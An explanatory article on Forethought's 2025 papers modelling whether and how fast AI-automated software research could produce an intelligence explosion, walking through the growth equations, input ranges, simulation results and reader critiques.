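# Forethought's 2025 models of the speed and size of a software intelligence explosion

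## What Forethought set out to estimate

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that do the research to produce their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that the machines it designed would design better ones again. His argument does not specify what the machines would improve. They might design better computer chips, build more chip factories, or write better programs for existing chips. In a software intelligence explosion, AI speeds up its own progress by improving only AI software, while the stock of chips stays the same.

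Forethought, a research group that works on large strategic questions about AI, published several papers on the possibility of a software intelligence explosion in 2025. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, March 2025) describes the feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, March 2025) examines whether the software feedback loop could sustain itself. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) presents a simulation of that loop. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote all three papers, had discussed the same scenario in a 2023 report, calling it a "software-only singularity".

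### Two sources of AI progress

Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute (computing power) or by improving the software. They can get more compute by spending more on chips or by using better ones. For example, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was mostly a larger GPT-2 trained on more data, yet it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Forethought counts as software every source of progress other than additional compute: the algorithms that train a model, the data, fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts an already trained model), scaffolding (ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps) and inference-time techniques (which have a model compute for longer before it answers).

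Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it measures hardware and software gains on one scale. A developer who finds a way to train the same model with half the computation doubles their effective compute, just as they would by buying twice as many chips. As an example of software gains, Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run the best image-recognition algorithms with the same results fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

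Because these quantities grow so fast, the papers measure them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and Houlden treat that growth as one year of AI progress and attribute half of it to compute and half to software. Three years at that rate would increase effective compute a thousandfold, which Davidson and colleagues equate with a jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

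Better software makes models more capable as well as more efficient, but capability has no natural unit. Davidson and Houlden therefore say that software has doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI has become smarter or faster by an amount that helps AI research just as much. They have to guess how many extra copies a smarter model is worth, and they call their assumptions about this speculative.

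### Why the loop through software could run faster

The slowest step in a feedback loop limits its speed. In software, that step is training a new model, which takes about three months for a leading system according to Davidson and colleagues, and much less when fine-tuning or a similar enhancement is enough. If AI designs better chips instead, factories have to adopt the new technology and then make enough of the new chips to matter. A new design can go into production within weeks. But Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months in recent years, which roughly suggests that it would take a year to make as many chips as already exist. Building new factories takes years.

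AI will also probably automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data they need from their own operations. Much of the expertise in chip design, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice at other firms, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

The usual objection to an intelligence explosion, that AI systems could hardly build better chips fast enough, is much weaker if software improvements alone can sustain the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson add a practical reason for studying this case. Most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of compute. Rapid software progress on existing chips would soon make such thresholds obsolete.

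### The argument of March 2025

Eth and Davidson first estimated how many copies of an AI model a company could run. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that used its training chips to run the finished model could run a great many copies at once. They put the number at probably hundreds of thousands for the systems of early 2025 and expected many millions within a few years. AI that could do all of an AI researcher's work would then soon supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, which would drastically shrink the effective workforce. Eth and Davidson acknowledged this but argued that efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed. Their ballpark guess was that the added labour would cut the doubling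 time of software efficiency from about six months to a month or two.

What happens after that depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But each improvement uses up ideas that were easy to find, so the next one takes more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. Now suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes three papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes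 three quarters as long as the one before. The total time stays below eight months however many doublings there are, so in the toy model software improves without limit within eight months of automation. Eth and Davidson say that in reality physical limits would eventually slow progress. The toy model shows that the tipping point is where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and that progress accelerates if it takes less.

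Outside the toy model, Forethought expresses the same condition with a single number, the returns to research (r). This is how many times software doubles when cumulative research labour (all the work done in the field so far) doubles. At r = 2, doubling that labour doubles software twice, making it four times as good.

The value of r determines whether software progress accelerates once AI does the research. One doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative labour, so cumulative labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI workers available, so the time required changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2. When r is 1, that factor is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. When r is 2, it is about 0.71, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

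Eth and Davidson work through two cases, both with a first doubling that takes one month. At r = 3, the following doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The lower value produces a fizzle, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they consider comparable to recent yearly growth from software and hardware combined. So the arrival of automated research could be eventful even if r is below 1. The calculation assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. Eth and Davidson call this unrealistic, and a more realistic assumption would bring both cases closer to steady exponential growth.

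To estimate whether r is above or below 1, Forethought compared the pace of past software improvements with the growth in the number of human researchers, and judged that r was probably above 1. But computing power also grew over those years. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, so some of the progress attributed to people in this comparison may have come from the additional chips. If compute were fixed, that contribution would stop growing.

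Eth and Davidson partly answer this by pointing out that more efficient software lets experiments run on less compute. If better algorithms let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that size. But growing hardware has not only increased the number of experiments; it has also allowed them at new scales, where nobody had yet tried to develop algorithms. Each new scale brought easy discoveries, which would not recur if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson concede that returns might diminish much more steeply for this reason, and they lowered their best guess for r to a range that includes 1.

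Eth and Davidson have a stronger reply to the second obstacle, training time. If every generation of AI has to go through months of training, extra research labour cannot bring the next generation much closer. But a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a factor of ten for a more powerful model. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine tenths as long, they fit into twenty months. Acceleration is slower as a result, because the part of the gain used to shorten training cannot also improve the model. r still has to stay above 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it.

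Forethought put the overall probability between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stayed constant once AI could fully automate AI research and that human social factors did not interfere. The researchers hesitated to give a figure because they did not want readers to anchor on it.

### The question of size

Knowing whether r is above 1 lets us predict whether progress will speed up at first, but little else. Accelerations that begin at the same r could stop after a tenfold improvement or a ten-billionfold one. Telling these apart requires a starting speed and a ceiling, and the March paper estimated neither carefully. Its one-month doubling time was largely illustrative, and it described the distance to the limits of software as tremendously uncertain. Announcing the August paper, Houlden wrote that the earlier work "never addressed" how big the explosion would be.

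Other writers' answers varied widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), drew on chess algorithms, human evolution and economic growth, and allowed for an explosion lasting anywhere from seconds to years. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), was uncertain about the speed but found it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden's estimate falls in between and is based mainly on recent evidence from machine learning. They think an explosion would probably compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not ten.

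### The starting point and the scenario

For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden had to specify how much research labour automation would supply. The March paper had introduced the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, but did not quantify the labour it would supply. The August paper defines ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies total research labour by 900. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 artificial ones, whose average ability matches the average of the people they replace but falls short of the best of them. Real systems would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so Davidson and Houlden count as ASARA any AI that would affect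 the pace of progress as much as those 30 fast copies per researcher.

Davidson and Houlden stipulated the factor of 900 because "full automation" could mean anything from a tenfold to a hundred-thousandfold increase in research labour, and AI would pass through the whole range as it improved. If they had picked a value near the bottom, the simulated explosion would begin slowly and build up over several years. Real developers would be adding chips during that time, so a model with constant compute would miss the much quicker acceleration those chips would bring. If they had picked a value near the top, a large part of the explosion would be over before the simulation began, because only rapid software progress could have produced such powerful AI. They chose a point in the middle, and they consider it more important to keep to one definition than to find the right one. They also ran a variant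 in which automation arrives gradually, which avoids the choice.

In the scenario, one AI developer deploys ASARA internally and fully automates its AI research. After that, people do not delay the work to understand what the systems have developed, make sure that development is safe or assess legal risks. The compute available for AI research remains constant, and each doubling of effective compute continues to improve capabilities by as much as it has in recent years.

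Constant compute is a conservative assumption, as the authors say, because a developer would probably keep acquiring chips. Leaving out human delays makes the forecast too fast for any company that stops to check its systems. The assumption about scaling could be wrong in either direction. Developers may have to use a significant share of their compute to generate high-quality data, which past progress did not require, or they may find new architectures that make better use of extra compute than today's do.

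## How the simulation works

The simulation goes through each doubling of software in turn and records how long it takes. Davidson and Houlden derive that time from a standard economic model of research and set a limit on how far software can improve. They run the program, which Davidson described in a reply to readers as "literally four lines of code", many times with different inputs.

### The three equations

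Economists use what they call semi-endogenous growth models to describe technologies in which ideas get harder to find, so that steady progress needs an ever larger research workforce. In this case AI does the research, and the workforce grows as the technology improves. The model consists of three equations:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

In the first equation, S is the level of software, Ṡ is its rate of increase, and R is the total research input. The exponent λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way when they work in parallel, which economists call "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better. At their median value of 0.25, each doubling of S lowers its growth rate by about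 16% unless the research input rises.

The second equation combines cognitive labour (L), the thinking that goes into designing better software, with the compute available for experiments (C). It is a Cobb-Douglas function, and the exponent α is the weight on labour. Doubling both inputs doubles R. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5, so doubling labour alone multiplies R by 1.41, and increasing it a hundredfold multiplies R by ten. More labour always raises R, even if compute is fixed, because a Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. With a lower elasticity, fixed compute would limit how high extra labour could raise R.

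The third equation closes the feedback loop by making the company's research labour proportional to its software, so doubling the software doubles the labour. The constants a, b, c and d only set the scale, and they drop out once the initial rate of software improvement is specified.

Making labour proportional to software requires treating a smarter AI as a larger number of AIs. A reader questioned this on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson also posted the paper, arguing that a superhuman researcher might make advances in a month that no number of ordinary researchers could make, and that little can be learned from data on human researchers about how many such advances there are to find. Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress. He estimates the effect of a small gain in ability today and assumes that every further gain of the same size has the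 same proportional effect. Suppose that making all researchers one standard deviation more productive helps as much as tripling their number, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. A gain of two standard deviations would then count as nine times as many researchers and make progress 2.25 times as fast.

This can't be literally true, because a company already running millions of copies would gain little from tripling them again. Davidson hopes this error roughly cancels the error of counting intelligence as copies. As a rough check, he compared his median inputs with a separate calculation based on a survey of AI researchers and an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Davidson's inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers' progress 4 times as fast, while the separate calculation gave only 2.2 times. Part of the gap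 exists because Greenblatt assumed some of the extra compute would go into more and faster copies, but Davidson still thought he himself might have given too much weight to gains in ability.

Another reader objected that S includes training data. Much recent progress came from training larger models on text that already existed, mainly on the internet, and more research labour would not find another source of that size. Davidson conceded that neglecting data was one of the model's biggest weaknesses. AI systems would have to produce their own data, for instance by building virtual environments to practise in. He thought that with abundant labour this might work better than internet text, which is poorly suited to teaching real-world tasks, but the three equations do not take this into account.

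### From the equations to a doubling time

Putting the third equation into the second, and the result into the first, gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1−α))

Since compute does not change, the growth rate depends only on S. In the exponent, λα stands for the extra labour that better software supplies and β for the harder problems it leaves. If λα is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves.

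The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling of software multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden then rewrite this with fewer parameters, chosen so that they can estimate them more directly:

p = λα

r = λα / β

The first, p, is the parallel-labour exponent. If the number of researchers working at once doubles, the pace of software progress is multiplied by 2^p, a rise of 23% at p = 0.3. The second, r, is the returns to research, which equals λα/β. If labour doubles while compute stays fixed, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λα), and each doubling of software then divides it by 2^β. Growth returns to its original rate after λα/β doublings of software, so r is the number of software doublings that one doubling of labour can support.

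With these definitions, β − λα equals p(1/r − 1), and the rule becomes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

At the median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the next doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the current one.

The rule Eth and Davidson used in March is the special case p = 1, in which doubling the number of researchers always doubles the pace of their work. A smaller p leaves the tipping point at r = 1 but makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual. With p = 0.3, the fifth doubling in the March example with r = 3 takes about 17 days instead of 4.8, and at r = 0.7 it takes 43 days instead of 100.

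### The ceiling

If r stayed above 1 forever, software would improve without limit in a finite time, as in the March toy model. At the median inputs, that would take about eleven months. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by setting a ceiling, the effective limits of software, and lowering r by a fixed amount after each doubling:

r after the next doubling = current r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from the start to the ceiling)

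After half of the doublings to the ceiling, r is half its starting value. At the ceiling, r is zero and no amount of labour can improve software further. Progress starts to slow as soon as r drops below 1. A run that starts at r = 1.2 reaches this point after a sixth of the doublings, one that starts at 2 after half, and one that starts at 3.6 after 72%.

Davidson and Houlden have no evidence for this straight-line decline and say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop sharply while software is still far from its limits, perhaps because large improvements need huge experiments that a company with fixed compute cannot run. Returns might also hold steady until software is within a factor of ten of the limits. Davidson told readers that he found the rule too optimistic when r starts high. If r were 4 and the limits 15 orders of magnitude away, he thought there was a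 good chance r would fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, whereas the straight-line rule would keep it above 1 for more than eleven orders of magnitude.

### Inputs and units

A single run needs four numbers. Davidson and Houlden give each one a range:

| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Distribution | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform | Mostly surveys and interviews with AI researchers |
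| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform | Historical data, with adjustments |
| Distance to effective limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform | Comparison with the human brain, and guesswork |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform | Judgement; the authors know of no good evidence for λ |

A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely, while a log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. Drawing r from a log-uniform distribution puts about 58% of the draws above 1, which is the basis for Forethought's estimate that progress has roughly a 60% chance of accelerating at first.

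The initial speed-up is the easiest input to interpret, because it changes only the pace of the explosion. If it doubles, every doubling of software takes half as long. Davidson suggested doubling the initial speed-up in the online version of the model to approximate the effect of doubling compute. In the growth equation, doubling C speeds up progress by only 23% at the median values, because C covers only experiments. But a company with twice the chips could also run more AI researchers and train better ones.

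Two more assumptions are the same in every run. The first is that software was doubling every three months before ASARA. This is faster than most published figures because of how Davidson and Houlden define a doubling. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency (how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability) doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. They then halve it to three because a developer gains more from using a doubling of training efficiency to build a more capable model than from running twice as many copies of the old one.

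The other fixed assumption is that software and compute contributed equally to recent AI progress. This is used to convert software doublings into years of AI progress. At one doubling every three months, software doubled four times a year and accounted for half a year of progress. A full year of progress from software alone therefore takes eight doublings, three years takes 24, and ten years takes 80.

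Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling in years, but the program takes it in doublings, so the same conversion should apply. A footnote in the paper, however, gives the rate as four doublings a year. If these were doublings of software, the most distant ceiling in the range, 16 years, would be 64 doublings away. At eight doublings per year of progress, that is eight years of progress, and no run could produce more. Yet Davidson and Houlden report that 18% of runs produce at least ten years of progress within one year.

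The footnote probably refers to doublings of effective compute, as its wording suggests. The authors count each of these as about two doublings of software, which brings the rate back to eight software doublings a year. Results from the online tool fit this reading. A reader who set r to 3.6 and left the other inputs alone found about a 60% chance of ten years of progress within a year, and the ceiling is more than ten years away in 60% of its range. When Davidson raised the ceiling's upper bound to 22 years, the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%. That could not happen at four software doublings a year, because even a ceiling of 22 years would then allow only 11 years of progress.

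### A run with the median inputs

With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. Software is then twice as good, and the rule shortens the next doubling by 3.4%, to 11.0 days. Each doubling also lowers r, by 1.2 ÷ 88, or about 0.014, if the ceiling is 88 doublings away (11 years at eight doublings a year). The third doubling takes 10.7 days, the fourth 10.3 and the fifth 10.1.

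The table follows the run through its first year and compares it with one whose ceiling is only 44 doublings away, as a literal reading of the footnote would imply. The figures were calculated from the published rule and are not output from the authors' code.

| Doubling | r, ceiling at 88 | Days, ceiling at 88 | r, ceiling at 44 | Days, ceiling at 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
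| 2nd | 1.19 | 11.0 | 1.17 | 11.0 |
| 3rd | 1.17 | 10.7 | 1.15 | 10.7 |
| 5th | 1.15 | 10.1 | 1.09 | 10.2 |
| 10th | 1.08 | 9.0 | 0.95 | 9.8 |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 | 0.79 | 11.6 |
| 20th | 0.94 | 8.8 | 0.68 | 15.3 |
| 26th | 0.86 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 34.0 |
| Doublings in 12 months | | 35.5 | | 26.0 |
| Years of AI progress in 12 months | | 4.4 | | 3.2 |

With the ceiling at 88 doublings, progress is fastest at the sixteenth doubling, about five months in, when a doubling takes only a quarter less time than the first. Software makes three years' worth of progress in a little over seven months, but by the end of the year it is improving more slowly than at the start. So in the median run, most of the speed comes from the initial jump when ASARA arrives, and the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing during the first several months.

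The nearer ceiling barely changes the first few doublings, but r falls twice as fast and drops below 1 after the eighth. By the twenty-sixth, a doubling takes more than a month. Even so, the run passes three years' worth of progress after about ten months.

Changing r has a much larger effect. With the other inputs at their medians and the ceiling at 88 doublings, a run that starts at r = 0.4 produces only about eight doublings in twelve months. That is one year of progress at the pace AI companies have kept in recent years, though without any new chips. A run that starts at r = 3.6 produces 87 doublings in less than three and a half months. The last doubling takes almost five more months, so software reaches its ceiling, 11 years of progress above the starting point, after about eight months.

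One reader complained that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified, and another that errors in the inputs could grow out of control in a process with many interacting parts. Davidson answered that the model has few parts and that anyone can trace how each input affects the result. He is right about the calculation, but varying r alone across the authors' range of uncertainty gives results from one to eleven years of progress, so a single run is of little use as a forecast.

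### Sampling the inputs

Davidson and Houlden use a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a value for every input from its range and applies the rule doubling by doubling. Davidson and Houlden then check whether the run contains a one-year or four-month period with at least a given amount of AI progress. They report the share of runs with such a period as the probability.

Forethought draws r and p independently of each other and discusses an objection to doing so. Both quantities contain λα, since p equals λα and r equals λα/β, so it might seem better to draw the more basic quantities, λα and β, and calculate r from them. Drawing r and p instead has the odd consequence that, for a given r, the simulation treats ideas as getting harder to find more quickly when parallel labour is more productive. If r is 2, for example, β has to be 0.075 when p is 0.15 and 0.3 when p is 0.6.

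Davidson and Houlden defend this on the grounds that historical data provide an estimate of r, but not of λα or β separately. The data show how fast research inputs grew and how fast software improved, and the ratio of those growth rates is an estimate of r. If labour turned out to be more productive than previously thought, but the historical ratio stayed the same, then ideas must also have been getting harder to find more quickly than previously thought. Drawing β separately would ignore this relationship. With β held at 0.25, for example, the range for p alone would spread r from 0.6 to 2.4, whatever the historical data showed. They accept that a more sophisticated procedure is possible but doubt that it would change the results much, because they are far more uncertain about the values of the inputs.

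Their defence does not cover the link between p and the initial speed-up. One of their methods for estimating the speed-up applies the same equations to the arrival of ASARA. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 30^(λα), and having each of them think thirty times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^α. At the median values, together these give a speed-up of about 15. If α were 0.25 instead of 0.5, p would fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and the speed-up to about 4. So if research labour matters more, both the initial speed-up and p should be higher, but the simulation draws them independently. Drawing them jointly would pair the fastest starts with the strongest acceleration in runs where r is above 1, and would probably make very large explosions somewhat more common.

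## What the simulation forecast

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulation runs, software improvements alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year. In 18%, they produced at least ten years of progress in that time. Davidson and Houlden round these results to 60% and 20% and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Software improvements produced at least three years of progress within four months in 41% of runs, and at least ten years in 12%.

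These percentages apply only within the scenario, in which a company has fully automated its research, nobody stops to check the results and no new chips arrive. A run counts if progress is fast enough in any year, even if it starts slowly, so 57% is not the chance that the first year after ASARA would bring three years of progress.

Software accounts for half of a normal year of AI progress, so fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast, averaged over the year, as it did in 2020–2024. Fitting ten years into one requires it to improve twenty times as fast. An initial speed-up of 2, the lowest in the assumed range, only makes up for the missing growth in compute, so overall progress stays at its recent pace.

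### Two variants of the simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran two variants to see whether more realistic assumptions would change the forecast. One allows for the time it takes to train new models, and the other has automation arrive gradually.

| Simulation | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
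| Retraining time | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual boost | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The initial speed-up already reflects how long training takes when ASARA arrives. In the retraining variant, the developer also uses part of its later software gains to shorten training, as in the March paper. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the developer uses one doubling of software to halve training time. The pace therefore doubles after N + 1 doublings of software instead of N. At r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, for example, the number of doublings needed rises from about 5.6 to 6.6. In the rule for the next doubling time, the exponent x = p(1/r − 1) becomes x ÷ (1 + |x|).

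The new exponent also makes slowdowns gentler, because a developer whose progress is slowing can use longer training runs. The overall results hardly change. The small rise in the ten-year figures could be noise, since the main simulation gave 56% and 17% when the authors repeated it for this comparison. If the rise is real, it probably comes from the last stretch before the ceiling, where the original rule can make each doubling take many times as long as the one before. With the new exponent, each doubling takes at most twice as long as the one before, so simulation runs with a ceiling just over ten years away get there sooner.

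In the main simulation ASARA arrives all at once, but weaker systems would speed up research before then and use up some of the easy improvements. To account for this, the gradual boost variant has AI initially make software progress 10% faster. The boost then grows steadily over five years to the full speed-up drawn for that run. Davidson and Houlden attribute this growth to rising compute, which they assume doubles twelve times in that time.

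They also changed two inputs because the variant simulates the software progress that would happen before ASARA. Their main estimate of r includes a deduction for that progress, from 1.7 to 1.2. They removed the deduction and drew r from a range of 0.57 to 5.1. They also moved the ceiling three years further away, to between 9 and 19 years.

A LessWrong reader was puzzled that this variant produced larger explosions, because the paper warns that ASARA would have less impact if earlier systems had already found the easy improvements. Davidson replied that removing the deductions had a bigger effect than making automation gradual. He wrote that with unchanged inputs, the variant would give a slower explosion.

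The variant's inputs favor faster progress than the main simulation's. At the medians, r starts at 1.7 with the ceiling 14 years of progress away, so after three years' worth of progress r is still about 1.34. The main simulation starts with the same 11 years left, but with r at only 1.2. Davidson and Houlden consider the variant consistent with their view that ten years of progress in one year is somewhat unlikely, but its 32% is nearly double the main result. The difference comes from accounting for the same earlier progress in two ways.

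### What drives the numbers

The full simulation gives a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten. The chances are almost the same without the feedback loop, if software progress jumps when ASARA arrives and then stays at that pace. Three years of progress in one would then need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and 60% of the assumed range lies above that. Ten years in one would need a speed-up of at least 20, and 17% of the range lies above that. The 60% and 17% are calculated from the published range and do not appear in the paper.

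The same test gives very different results for four months. Three years of progress in that time would need a speed-up of 18, and only 21% of the range is higher. Ten years of progress would need a speed-up of 60, which is outside the range. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months and a 12% chance of ten, so about half of the 41% and all of the 12% depend on acceleration after ASARA arrives.

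r still matters for the one-year forecast. The table below gives the initial speed-up a run needs to make three years of progress in one year, and the share of the assumed range that is high enough. It also gives the corresponding share for four months. The figures were calculated from the published rule, with p at 0.3 and the ceiling 11 years away.

| r at the start | Speed-up needed for 3 years in 1 year | Share of range high enough | Share for 3 years in 4 months |
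|---|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 6 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 98 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 21% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 51% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 68% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.8 | 0.7 | 100% | 96% |

The initial speed-up determines whether a run fits three years of progress into one in only about a third of draws. In about 40% of draws, r starts at 1.5 or more, and even the smallest speed-up in the range is enough. In another quarter, r starts below about 0.7, and even the largest is too small. Averaged over the range of r, about 58% of runs fit the three years of progress into one year and about 44% fit it into four months, close to the published results. The one-year figure is similar to the constant-pace figure because the runs that the feedback loop helps are roughly offset by the runs in which progress fades too soon.

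In the simulation, the chance of three years of AI progress in one year is near zero if r is 0.6 and near 100% if r is 1.8. The published 57% mostly reflects uncertainty about the value of r.

For the ten-year case, the constant-pace test gives 17%, close to the reported 18%, but only because it ignores the ceiling. The ceiling is more than ten years away in only 60% of the assumed range, so including it would reduce the 17% to about 10%. Acceleration then raises the figure to 18%.

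Readers and Davidson reran the online version of the model with different settings, and the chance of ten years in one year changed a great deal:

| Change to the main simulation | Chance of 10 years in 1 year |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Most distant ceiling raised from 16 to 22 years | About 25% |
| r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling | 33% |
| r starts at 3.6 in every run | About 60% |
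| No ceiling | About 60% |

The LessWrong reader who made most of these changes explained that, without a ceiling, any run with r above 1 eventually accelerates without limit, and r is above 1 in about 60% of runs. With a ceiling, a run also needs room for ten years of progress, which is true in 60% of runs as well. Multiplying the two gives roughly a third. The forecast is lower because r falls well before software reaches the ceiling, so a run needs r to start somewhat above 1 and room for somewhat more than ten years of progress. Davidson agreed with this analysis.

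The three-year forecast is much less sensitive to the ceiling, because three years of progress end well short of even the nearest ceiling in the range. The reader found that having r decline towards a ceiling lowers the forecast by only five to ten percentage points, and it barely changed when Davidson raised the ceiling's upper bound to 22 years.

### Why no run is thirty times faster

Davidson and Houlden trust their broad conclusion more than the exact numbers. They write that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and possibly more than ten times, but "won't be 30X faster absent a major paradigm shift".

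The last part of this conclusion follows directly from an input. The ceiling is never more than 16 years of progress away, so no run can contain 30 years of progress, whether in one year or in total. The authors give this reason themselves, noting that 30 years of progress would require efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude. The claim is therefore as reliable as their estimate of the ceiling, which they describe as a massive remaining uncertainty. It also depends on averaging over a full year, since 12% of runs contain ten years of progress in four months, which is thirty times the recent pace.

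In the comments, a reader also questioned the exception for a paradigm shift that brought massive progress without a large increase in effective compute. The reader thought this was impossible by definition. Effective compute measures how much computing power the old methods would need to match the new ones, so any large gain in capability should raise it. If the old methods could never match the new ones, the increase would be infinite.

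Davidson replied that the size of the gain depends on which methods are used to measure it. He imagined a new kind of AI in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Measured against today's methods, such a shift could add more than ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, but measured against the new methods, algorithms might have improved by only a couple of orders of magnitude.

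The estimated ceiling applies to progress of the kind seen in recent years, and a paradigm shift is whatever lets AI get past it. This clarifies the exception but weakens the conclusion. Davidson and Houlden do not estimate how likely such a shift is. Research by AI far better than any human scientist might well be its most likely source, and nothing like that can occur in the simulation.

### How much three years of progress would be

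Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale with OpenAI's models. They count three years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three from ChatGPT to o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. If an explosion compressed three years of AI progress into one, a change of that size would happen in twelve months. Because the explosion would start from systems that match top human experts in every part of AI research, they expect it to end with AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields.

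Their other comparison uses effective compute, which would grow a millionfold in six years of progress. Using Greenblatt's rough conversion, they suggest this growth could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. So even the smaller explosion in the forecast would be a large event by historical standards. But both comparisons rely on the scenario's assumption about scaling.

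A year of AI progress can also be defined in different ways. Davidson's definition uses the pace of 2020–2024. That baseline stays the same if AI progress speeds up before ASARA arrives, so "three times as fast" does not necessarily mean three times as fast as the year before. In a discussion on X, the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed a different definition. Davidson called it a reasonable alternative and thought either one would help people understand the framework.

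Lifland also worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. It based its estimate of each stage's length mainly on how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without AI help. The scenario's team has since built newer models. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20% chance that an explosion would be faster than the scenario's median forecast.

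To compare its forecast with *AI 2027*, Forethought had to convert the scenario's milestones into years of progress. The scenario starts with a superhuman coder, which Forethought considers roughly equivalent to ASARA, and reaches a superintelligent AI researcher eight months later. By definition, the gap between this researcher and the best human expert is twice the gap between that expert and the median expert at a leading AI company.

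Davidson and Houlden assume that the median expert is about the thousandth best in the world. The gap between the median expert and the best is then a thousandfold improvement in rank, and twice that gap is a millionfold improvement. They add another factor of a hundred for the distance from ASARA to the best human. By Greenblatt's estimates, the resulting hundred-millionfold improvement corresponds to six orders of magnitude of effective compute, or six years of progress. The scenario therefore fits six years of progress into eight months, which is faster than their median forecast but not extreme.

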